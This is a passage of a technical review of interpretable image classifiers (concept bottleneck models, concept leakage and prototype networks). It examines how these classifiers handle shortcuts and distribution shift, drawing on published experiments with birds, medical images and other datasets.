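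Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) later trained a model called coop-CBM in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*. Its first stage predicts the concepts and also makes a provisional guess at the species, while its final stage receives only the concepts. The provisional guess comes from a network that learned from concept labels and has no bottleneck, so its accuracy under a shift would be nearly the comparison that TravelingBirds lacks. However, the researchers report the accuracy of the final stage instead.

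The coop-CBM experiments used a simpler shortcut than Koh and colleagues did, giving each species a plain background colour. The colour matched the species in 80% of training images but only 30% of the shifted test images. The standard model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 27.7%, and the joint bottleneck's from 83.6% to 32.9%. The best version of coop-CBM, which has an extra training term that pushes the internal representations of two images apart if they differ in a concept, fell from 85.8% to 36.2%. Repeated runs varied by two or three points, so the joint bottleneck's advantage of about five points over the standard model is modest. A program that read only the colour would have scored about 30% on the shifted test, so none of these models did much better than that. Colour predicted species less reliably in training than scenery did in Koh and colleagues' experiment, but it may have done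 so much damage because networks learn a flat colour more easily than a type of scenery.

In a second test, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained models to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, using a training set in which most blond people were women, then tested them on photographs with more blond men. The joint bottleneck scored 80.1%, compared with 76.3% for the standard model. The independent and sequential bottlenecks, which are stricter because training on the final answer can't change their concepts, did no better than the standard model, scoring 76.2% and 76.1%.

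### When the background is on the list of concepts

The bird attributes describe only birds, and people labelled them by hand. Many newer bottlenecks avoid hand labelling by using CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A developer writes or generates a list of phrases, and the match scores serve as concept values. If the list includes "beach" and "forest", the final stage can use the background through these named concepts.

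Researchers often test such models on Waterbirds, a two-class dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) compares three concept models with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that uses all of CLIP's features and no concepts. All four were between 97% and 99% accurate before the shift. On shifted backgrounds, the probe scored 54.1% and the concept models scored 32.0%, 45.0% and 46.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the concept models followed the background more often than the bird.

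On MetaShift, another dataset in which the surroundings change, the concept models instead did better than the probe, scoring between 83.7% and 90.5% compared with its 80.4%. A bottleneck whose concepts include scenery can evidently do better or worse than an ordinary classifier.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) reports more cases in which concept models did worse than an ordinary network. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network was 60.0% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background, while two concept models that score the image as a whole reached 54.6% and 57.9%. The researchers also generated pictures of dogs, with companion breeds mostly on snow and working breeds mostly in jungle. On these pictures, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, and the concept models reached 46.7% and 19.3%.

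Their own model did much better, with 72.0% on the birds and 87.4% on the dogs. It cuts the image into regions, scores the concepts in each region separately and learns how much weight to give each region. A bird and the lake behind it usually fall into different regions, so the model can learn to give the lake little weight.

Eisenberg and colleagues then removed parts of this model to see which mattered on Waterbirds. In the full version, a training term keeps the internal concept scores close to CLIP's scores for the named concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with that term and 72.0% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Giving all regions equal weight lowered worst-group accuracy to 66.5%. The gain in robustness therefore came from separating and weighting the regions, and tying the scores to named concepts added nothing measurable. The method still depends on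 names, because the software uses them to find the regions.

Two training methods that use labels for each bird's background, but no concepts, reached 86.0% and 92.9% accuracy on the worst group, so the concept-based methods were also not the most accurate.

### Deleting the wrong concepts

A shortcut is easy to find when it is one of a model's named concepts. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of deleting one. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds CLIP's features from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. They named each unit after the English word with the most similar CLIP representation, then built a classifier that used only five of these concepts per class. In their version of Waterbirds, every training bird appeared on the matching background.

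| Concepts in use | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.6% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 82.8% |
| Bird concepts only | 96.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% | 89.4% |
| No bird concepts | 95.0% | 85.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 60.8% |

With only bird concepts, the model gained about 15 points of accuracy on each of the combinations it had never seen and lost about two on the familiar ones. The model in the last row, which had no bird concepts at all, still classified about 95% of landbirds on land correctly, so a developer who tested only on such pictures would hardly have noticed anything wrong. Even after the edit, accuracy on waterbirds was 20 points lower on land than on water. The bird concepts may themselves respond to water, which would be a case of information getting past the named concepts.

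Deletion is less reliable than this one experiment suggests. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark the concepts in trained models that seemed irrelevant to the task. In a CLIP-based bottleneck trained on Waterbirds, removing the marked concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%, with large differences between sessions. In PIP-Net, a prototype network, removing them raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%.

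Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts matters. The CLIP-based model had roughly 10 to 30 concepts and may have relied on the background instead of the useful ones, while PIP-Net had 100 to 200 prototypes to draw on. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model of Rao and colleagues used only five concepts per class and improved when they edited it.

Retraining the edited model may not fix the problem, because the training data still contain the shortcut. When Enouen and Galhotra retrained the CLIP-based model after deleting concepts, it reached 33.2% accuracy on the worst group. Its original concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree", and after retraining, "bamboo" was among the most important.

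Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. For each image, let $v$ be the scores of the deleted concepts and $y$ the class. The method trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of $v$ and $y$ from pairs in which someone has shuffled the classes. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair is a shuffled one, the image gets the weight

$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

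Suppose the two classes are equally common and 95% of birds have the matching background. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of real pairs and 25% of shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of about 0.25/0.475, or 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of real pairs and also 25% of shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 10. Each bird on a mismatched background now counts 19 times as much as one on a matching background, and the background no longer predicts the class. The method then blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into images with low weights, for example bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

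CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9% for the CLIP-based model and 79.4% for PIP-Net. For the CLIP-based model, reweighting the training images alone did slightly better (55.6%), although results varied by about 15 points between sessions. The concepts are mainly an easy way to identify which training images contradict the shortcut. If no such images exist, as in the data of Rao and colleagues, the method has none to upweight.

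The improvement can also come with lower average accuracy. In a further test on celebrity photographs, in which a language model took over marking the concepts, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Adapting the concepts after deployment

Choi and colleagues tried to repair models with CONDA, a method that uses batches of unlabelled test images and needs neither human feedback nor the original training images. CONDA adjusts the concept detectors until the scores for each class are distributed as they were in training, refits the weights of the final layer, and then adds a few new concepts. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, the last two steps brought most of the improvement, which is consistent with the final layer having put too much weight on scenery.

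After adaptation, the three concept models reached 60.7%, 61.1% and 62.7% on shifted Waterbirds, up from 32.0%, 45.0% and 46.2%. They improved by learning to imitate predictors that were already more robust. Because the test images have no labels, the method takes labels from two predictors that use no concepts. One is the linear probe, and the other compares the image directly with a text description of each class. The second predictor alone scored 61.1% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on MetaShift, where the adapted concept models scored about 94%.

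Adaptation can therefore hurt when the concept model is the better of the two. On small photographs with added noise and other corruptions, one concept model scored 89.8% before adaptation and 85.1% afterwards. Adaptation also slightly changes what the concepts mean with every batch, so someone who checked them before deployment would have to check them again.

### Medical concepts and reversed confounds

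In all the experiments described so far, the concept detectors either learned from images that contained the shortcut or came ready-made from CLIP. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnoBo, a bottleneck for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Its detectors learn from a separate collection of medical images before the classifier is trained on any image with the shortcut.

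Yang and colleagues began by observing that even an untrained network, whose weights are random, turns an image into features that a linear classifier can learn from. On everyday photographs, the features of an untrained vision transformer (a common type of image network) gave an average accuracy of 30.7%, compared with 16.0% for raw pixels. On X-rays, the features gave 50.6% and raw pixels gave 53.2%. The researchers conclude that the usual architectures have built-in tendencies that suit everyday photographs but not medical images, and that medical knowledge could fill the gap.

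KnoBo gets this knowledge from text. The language model GPT-4 turns passages from PubMed, an archive of medical articles, into yes-or-no questions that a doctor could answer from the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The final list has 150 questions. For each one, a second language model reads 2,000 radiology reports and marks whether the finding is present. A simple classifier then learns to answer the question from the matching X-rays. No comparable reports existed for skin lesions, so an AI model wrote descriptions of about 57,000 photographs.

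The last stage adds up the 150 answers with learned weights. A language model states in advance whether each finding should count for or against each diagnosis, and training penalizes weights that disagree:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac{1}{N\,N_C}\,\big\lVert \tanh(W)-W_{\text{prior}}\big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of diagnoses, $N_C$ is the number of concepts, $W$ contains the learned weights, and each entry of $W_{\text{prior}}$ is +1 or −1. The tanh function maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. If a finding should count in favour of a diagnosis, a weight of 2 adds about 0.04 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1, and a weight of −2 adds about 1.96.

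To test KnoBo, Yang and colleagues built ten datasets in which a second factor perfectly separates two diagnoses in the training images. They reversed the pairing in the test images. In one dataset, all training patients with the first lung condition are of one sex and all those with the second are of the other. The factors for X-rays were sex, age, race, the patient's position and the image's source collection. For skin lesions they were sex, age, body site, skin colour and hospital. The researchers also used ten ordinary datasets with random splits.

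They report that KnoBo improved accuracy under reversal by 41.8% on X-rays and 22.9% on skin lesions, compared with a fine-tuned vision transformer. These are percentage points: accuracy rose from 17.0% to 58.8% and from 47.6% to 70.5%. (KnoBo's five individual scores on skin lesions average 71.9%, slightly more than the summary figure.)

| Test images | Fine-tuned network | Linear probe | Concept labels, no bottleneck | KnoBo |
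|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, same pairing as in training | 96.7% | 95.2% | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| X-rays, reversed pairing | 17.0% | 30.7% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| X-rays, ordinary datasets | 70.2% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 73.1% |
| Skin, same pairing as in training | 95.6% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 86.0% |
| Skin, reversed pairing | 47.6% | 52.1% | 59.1% | 70.5% |
| Skin, ordinary datasets | 84.3% | 82.8% | 77.2% | 78.1% |

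The researchers pretrained every network in the comparison on the same collections, so KnoBo had no outside images that the other models lacked. But KnoBo also learned 150 specific findings from the reports, which is different from pretraining on them. The fourth column controls for this difference with a model that learned from the same concept labels as KnoBo, but whose features were all passed to a linear classifier without a bottleneck. TravelingBirds has no matched control of this kind.

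On X-rays, KnoBo beat the fine-tuned network by 42 points, and this control beat it by 38. On skin lesions, the control achieved half of KnoBo's gain. Most of the improvement on X-rays therefore came from the concept labels and the way the control used its features. The bottleneck and the rule about signs together added less than four points.

The bottleneck's additional advantage in those averages comes almost entirely from the two datasets in which the diagnosis was paired with the source of the image. When the pairing of diagnosis and X-ray collection was reversed, the control scored 31.8% and KnoBo 52.3%. When the pairing of diagnosis and hospital was reversed for skin lesions, the control scored 27.9% and KnoBo 77.5%. Across the other eight datasets, KnoBo was ahead by only about 1.6 points on average, and it was 15 points behind on the X-ray dataset that paired diagnosis with age.

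A plausible reason is that equipment and image processing leave traces throughout an image, and a full set of features can capture much more of these traces than the answers to 150 medical questions can. Sex and age also affect what a doctor would see, so the answers may carry information about both.

Named concepts alone were not enough to keep accuracy high when the shortcut was reversed, as other bottlenecks in the same comparison did far worse than KnoBo. One that chose its concepts separately for each dataset, using training data that contained the shortcut, scored 34.8% on reversed X-rays. Another used the same concepts as KnoBo but added a second path around the bottleneck, and it scored 30.6%, almost the same as the linear probe's 30.7%.

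The medical literature contributed little. Accuracy on X-rays, averaged over normal and reversed pairings, was 72.9% when GPT-4 wrote the questions without reading any documents and 74.3% with the questions from PubMed. On skin lesions, the two scores were within 0.1 points of each other. The rule about signs helped somewhat more than the literature did on X-rays. Leaving it out lowered the overall score, which also includes the ordinary datasets, from 73.7% to 71.7%. On skin lesions, the rule made almost no difference.

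The quality of the detectors seems to have mattered more. Replacing the trained detectors with CLIP's match scores lowered the overall score to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin lesions. Training the detectors took fairly little data. With 100 reports per question instead of 2,000, the overall score on X-rays was still 72.1%. But some questions may not be answerable from the image. Two medical students rated 30 sampled X-ray questions at 3.7 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.8 for whether one could check them on the image.

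On ordinary datasets, KnoBo nearly matched the linear probe for X-rays but scored six points below the fine-tuned network for skin lesions. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on skin lesions to the smaller collection and its machine-written descriptions.

### From planted shortcuts to unplanned shifts

A reversed shortcut exaggerates how much a misleading cue will cost in practice, and KnoBo's figures give an estimate of by how much. Suppose that the pairing from training holds for a share $p$ of future patients and runs the other way for the rest. On X-rays the expected accuracies are

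$$96.7p+17.0(1-p)\ \text{ for the fine-tuned network}\quad\text{and}\quad 89.7p+58.8(1-p)\ \text{ for KnoBo.}$$

KnoBo is more accurate than the fine-tuned network if $p$ is below about 0.86. If the second factor is unrelated to the diagnosis, so that $p$ is 0.5, KnoBo's accuracy is 74% and the fine-tuned network's is 57%. On skin lesions the threshold is about 0.70. In a clinic where the old pattern still holds for nine patients in ten, the fine-tuned network would make more correct diagnoses in both cases, but its errors would fall mainly on the patients who don't fit the pattern.

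Experimenters also know which shortcut they planted. The six people who edited concept lists for Enouen and Galhotra could recognize "forest" as irrelevant to birds, and Eisenberg and colleagues' regions help because a lake and a duck occupy different parts of the picture. An unplanned shortcut may have no name or separate location. In an X-ray, it might be a slight difference in contrast between two machines. The results on the two datasets with reversed image sources are encouraging because KnoBo resisted a cue that nobody had listed or deleted. But both sources had appeared in training, paired with the opposite diagnoses. A new hospital could also change how the findings look and cause errors in the concept detectors.

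The plain bottleneck's advantage disappears under image corruptions, which affect the bird as well as the background. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested the bird photographs with seven kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and fog. The standard model averaged 63.3% accuracy, and the independent, sequential and joint bottlenecks averaged 62.3%, 61.8% and 63.4%. On images of tumour tissue, all three bottlenecks were one to two points worse than the standard model. Coop-CBM beat the standard model on both datasets, by less than two points on the birds and about 2.5 on the tissue.

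Choi and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shift between hospitals. They used Camelyon17, the tumour slides on which the ordinary model in *WILDS* lost more than 20 points at a new hospital, but built their models on a version of CLIP pretrained on many kinds of medical images. The linear probe scored 92.1% on the original hospitals and 93.7% on the new one. The three concept models went from 89.1% to 89.7%, from 97.0% to 95.0% and from 94.2% to 91.8%. Better pretraining had apparently removed most of the problem before any concepts were added. Because the linear probe lost no accuracy at the new hospital, this test can't show whether a bottleneck would have prevented a loss.

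## Tests for information that bypasses the named concepts

Leakage may explain why the classifier of Rao and colleagues still did worse on waterbirds on land when it used only bird concepts.

### How a concept score carries extra information

Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell crows from blackbirds, which both have black wings. It gives "black wing" a probability of 0.97 for most crows and 0.91 for most blackbirds, perhaps because crows fill more of the photograph. A person checking the concepts sees "black wing" both times, which is correct. But the final stage receives the probabilities, so it can separate the species with a threshold at 0.94. The model's answer then depends on a difference that is unrelated to whether the wings are black and is missing from the explanation.

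*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) quantifies leakage as the drop in uncertainty about the answer $y$ when someone who knows the true concepts $c$ also learns the predicted ones, $\hat c$:

$$I(\hat c;\,y\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,\,c).$$

$H$ is uncertainty, measured here in bits. If the two species are equally common and "black wing" is the only concept, knowing the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. If the scores always separate the species, no uncertainty remains and the leakage is 1 bit. If they indicate the right species nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits remain and the leakage is 0.53 bits. Rounding both scores to "yes" reduces the leakage to zero.

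This measure can never exceed $H(y\mid c)$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that the 112 attributes in the standard bird task completely determine the species, so the measure is always zero there, even if the final stage relies on small differences between scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each predicted concept with its true value, using one measure for extra information about the answer and another for extra information about other concepts. Low values on these measures can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored 0.0017 for leakage about the answer, compared with 0.0523 for a plain bottleneck, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

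Joint training encourages leakage because the penalty for it is small. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering a blackbird's "black wing" score from 0.97 to 0.91 adds 0.064 to the concept error, and weighting that error by $\lambda=0.01$ reduces the addition to 0.0006. If the change lets the model tell two equally likely species apart, it can reduce the species error by 0.69. Parisini and colleagues saw this leakage in a toy task where the answer was "yes" if at least one of two concepts was present. At $\lambda=1$, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the answer. At $\lambda=0.01$, the distribution of those scores looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

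Leakage helps a model more when its concept list is incomplete. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so training can lead the model to encode signs of spread in its tumour grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the information about spread.

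### High accuracy from meaningless concepts

Leakage can occur without joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated this with "concepts" that each recorded only which side of a randomly placed boundary an input fell on. One network learned to predict these labels, and a second network then learned the answer from the predictions. The second network's accuracy rose with the number of random concepts, even when the predictions were rounded to yes or no, and was always higher with unrounded scores. Enough arbitrary facts together describe an input, so a long list of concepts can pass on almost all the information in it.

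In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on bottlenecks that get their concepts from pretrained image-text models. One of their concept lists contained 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and another contained vocabulary from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. With either list, the models scored above 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of everyday photographs.

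The cause is simple algebra. Many of these models multiply the image features $h$ by one matrix to get concept scores, then multiply the scores by another to get the answer. Since

$$W_f(W_c\,h)=(W_fW_c)\,h,$$

the two steps amount to one. With enough concepts, the combined matrix can equal that of any linear classifier, so the model is a linear probe with labels attached. There is no reason to expect it to be more robust than the probe on shifted inputs.

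Tapli and colleagues inserted a non-linear layer before the concepts to stop the two steps from merging. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to about 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. A large drop with irrelevant concepts is therefore evidence that the concepts contribute to accuracy, but not that they are the model's only source of information.

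### Concepts detected from the wrong part of the image

A concept detector can also be accurate while relying partly on pixels that aren't specific to the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga describes earlier work by Margeloiu and colleagues that found this using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. Later work by Raman and colleagues found that a model's concept representations may not reflect where the concept is in the image.

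A concept detector can respond to the wrong feature even without leakage. If black wings and black tails always occur together in training, a detector that responds to the tail can give exactly the right value for "black wing". It fails when a shift introduces birds with black tails and white wings. Independent training removes the reward for leakage but doesn't solve this problem. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports saliency maps that suggest concepts were poorly grounded under independent, sequential and joint training alike. However, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues cite work that found explanations of this kind unreliable.

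### Does standard training create a bottleneck at all?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these models do not limit each internal score to information about its named concept. Training requires the score to contain that information but allows it to contain other information too. In the extreme case, the score for "black wing" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

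One test left some properties off the concept list and estimated how much the model's internal scores reduced uncertainty about them for someone who already knew the true concepts. In one set of generated pictures, the task was to name an object's shape, and the omitted properties included the floor and wall colours. An ordinary network's scores removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about these colours, while a standard bottleneck's removed 18.1%. The bottleneck's scores also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. On bird photographs, both models' scores removed 3.8% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes. The standard bottleneck therefore filtered out some information in the generated pictures but no detectable amount in the bird photographs.

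Accuracy gives a second sign of leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts. On another set of generated pictures, the standard bottleneck scored 99.9%, while two types of model with a stricter bottleneck scored 24.2%, a rough estimate of that limit.

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each internal score towards a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if present and −3 if absent, so all black-winged birds should get nearly the same score for black wings. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all measurable leakage from the generated pictures, and accuracy on the second set fell to 24.9%. The penalty was less effective at removing leakage from photographs. On birds, the uncertainty removed fell only from 3.8% to 2.4%, while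 species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

Galliamov and colleagues also penalize information that the concepts retain about the input, but accuracy usually rose in their experiments. On aPY, a varied collection of real-world photographs, the accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck rose from 79.7% to 86.0%. On birds, the same type of model gained about two points, and its score on one leakage measure fell from 4.69 to 2.00.

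It is unclear whether the penalty caused these gains by keeping information out. The plain bottlenecks sometimes retained less information about the input than the penalized ones, and tests of six penalty strengths were inconclusive. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain models discard useful information along with the useless. Both groups' main experiments used the same kind of images for testing and training, so they don't show whether either penalty helps out of distribution.

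### Extra channels and leakage poisoning

Other researchers let the missing information through on purpose. A *hybrid* bottleneck adds unlabelled units beside the concepts, and the final stage receives both. Papers call such a route a *side channel*. A *concept embedding model* represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and computes both from the image. It blends them according to the concept's predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

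$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,c_i^{+}(x)+(1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^{-}(x).$$

Correcting the concept sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. But the selected list still depends on the image $x$ and can contain much more information than whether the concept is present.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these designs, including their own model, MixCEM, on bird and animal photographs, first with all the concepts and then with a random quarter of the bird concepts or a tenth of the animal concepts. The accuracies below are for ordinary test images, before any correction.

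| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, 25% of concepts | Animals, all concepts | Animals, 10% of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain joint bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

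Removing most of the concepts lowered the plain bottleneck's score by 11 to 15 points, but lowered the scores of the models with extra channels by about two points at most. The extra channels evidently supplied nearly all the information that the missing concepts would have.

The researchers then added "salt and pepper" noise, which sets scattered values in an image to their minimum or maximum, and simulated an expert correcting the models' concepts in random order. Once every concept had been corrected, the plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. The concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy images.

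Correcting every concept in a plain bottleneck changes $f(\hat c)$ to $f(c)$, which no longer depends on the image, so the noise can't affect it. In a model with an extra channel $z(x)$, the same corrections change $f(\hat c, z(x))$ to $f(c, z(x))$. The noise still reaches the final stage through $z(x)$, which may now take values that never occurred in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. When they plotted the embedding model's internal values, clean and noisy images formed separate clusters, even after every concept was corrected.

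MixCEM closes the channel when the concept predictions become uncertain. Each concept has two constant lists of numbers, $\bar c_i^{+}$ and $\bar c_i^{-}$, which are the same for every image, and two lists of adjustments, $r_i^{+}(x)$ and $r_i^{-}(x)$, that depend on the image. The model combines them as

$$c_i^{\pm}(x)=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x),$$

where $H(\hat p_i)$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.97 the adjustment has 81% of its full strength, at 0.91 it has 56%, and at 0.5 it disappears. Training also drops adjustments at random and penalizes wrong answers from the constant lists alone, so the final stage learns to work without the channel.

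On noisy images, correcting concepts helped MixCEM far more than it helped the other models with extra channels. With a tenth of the animal concepts, the reported improvement over the concept embedding model was up to about 48%. The researchers also compared each model with an ideal classifier that knows only the corrected concepts, since a model that also sees the image should do at least as well. Among the models with extra channels, only MixCEM usually matched this classifier, although it fell short on one dataset and briefly on another. It also benefited more from correction under blur, lower resolution and a change from plain to coloured digits.

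When MixCEM had a quarter of the bird concepts and no expert corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%. The concept embedding model's accuracy under the same noise was 24.1%. Most of MixCEM's benefit therefore depends on an expert who can still recognize the concepts in the noisy image.

Uncertainty may also be an unreliable sign of a shortcut. Noise makes concept predictions less confident, but a familiar forest behind an unfamiliar bird could make a wrong prediction confident and leave open the channel that bypasses the concepts. MixCEM had mixed results on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds are shuffled. With an incomplete concept list and every concept corrected, it beat a concept embedding model trained on simulated corrections by more than ten points. With the full concept list and no corrections, it did worse than a model that builds its concepts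 from constant lists. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant lists help against shortcuts because they block information unrelated to the concepts.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the study of leakage poisoning, has since defended leakage as necessary when the concept list is incomplete, which it usually is. With 22 bird concepts, a leak-free bottleneck identified 47.6% of species, while a hybrid with 500 extra units identified 73.3% and detected the concepts almost as well. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) partly supports this view. It argues that extra information about the answer can be useful if developers control it, but that extra information about other concepts is always undesirable.

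The hybrid succeeded because its training also penalized errors in the answer it gave when every predicted concept was replaced with its true value. Large hybrids trained without this term barely responded to correction. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the leak-free model. The two models shared 4.3 of these inputs on average when the hybrid was trained with the term, and 2.0 when it was trained without it. By these measures, the leaky hybrid trained with the term used concepts much as the leak-free model did, and it was far more accurate.

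This defence doesn't cover distribution shift. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to rebut the concern. Nothing in the training term prevents the 500 extra units from recording the background if that helps identify the species.

A second objection is that people rarely correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained hybrids on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above its uncorrected level at some point.

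Correcting a concept to its true value can make a model's answers worse. Suppose a detector gets "black wing" wrong for one bird in ten, and the extra channel signals when it is wrong. The final stage can learn to reverse the concept whenever it receives the signal, so every answer is right. If a person then corrects the concept, the final stage reverses the corrected value and gets one bird in ten wrong. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm from correction can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage. These require the channel to hold all the missing information, and the information about each concept to stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues also point out that a half-corrected set of concepts can be out of distribution for the final stage, because that combination of values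 may never have occurred in training.

Their remedy adds a training term that penalizes any correction that increases the error. It reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average worst increase in error from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. That share counts increases of any size, so it makes the problem look larger than the error figures do. The main experiments again used only images like those in training. Of the remedies described here, only MixCEM has been tested substantially on shifted inputs.

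A developer with an incomplete concept list therefore has to choose between accuracy, useful corrections and robustness. Corrections to a plain bottleneck work well even on noisy images, but with a quarter of the bird concepts the bottleneck was 15 points less accurate than an ordinary network. An open channel recovers that accuracy on familiar images but makes corrections unreliable on shifted ones. MixCEM comes closest to combining accuracy with reliable corrections, but it loses up to about two points on familiar images, and its safeguard depends on the shift making the concept predictions uncertain. A more complete concept list would reduce the need for a channel, but someone would have to label the extra concepts, and the detectors could still learn them from the wrong part of the image.

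## Stress tests of prototype networks

A prototype network learns its typical parts from images labelled only with a class, so it needs no concept labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard design, ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's accuracy was comparable to an ordinary network's on the 200 bird species used in the bottleneck experiments.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

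The first layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describe each patch by a list of 128 to 512 numbers. A *prototype* is another list of the same length. If $z$ is a patch and $p$ a prototype, their similarity is

$$\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. The network scores all 49 patches against the prototype and keeps the highest score. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best patch scored 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31.

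Each species has ten prototypes, so the last layer receives 2,000 scores and computes a weighted sum of them for each species. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, and a later training stage adjusts these weights.

Two extra loss terms shape the prototypes during training. The *clustering loss* is low when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species, and the *separation loss* is low when the image's patches are far from the prototypes of other species. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that people can view it as a picture.

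People can easily follow the picture and the weighted sum, but not the similarity comparison that links them. The network measures distance between its own internal numbers, and training does not require patches that are close by this measure to look alike to a person. The frame around the picture can also mislead. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the match depends on the entire image, although the heat map suggests it depends on a head or a wing. They designed PixPNet to correct this.

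There is also less reason to expect a prototype network to resist shortcuts than a concept bottleneck. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, but the separation loss favours features found in only one species. In TravelingBirds, where each species had its own type of scenery, a patch of forest path would have satisfied both losses just as well as a beak would. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, note that these networks do learn patches of sky, sea and foliage as prototypes, and also text printed on lung X-rays.

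### Matches that make no sense to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They took images of birds that the network classified correctly and changed the pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 to move a prototype's best match to another part of the image. After the change, a prototype of a bird's head could match the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had originally given the head, while the network still predicted the correct species.

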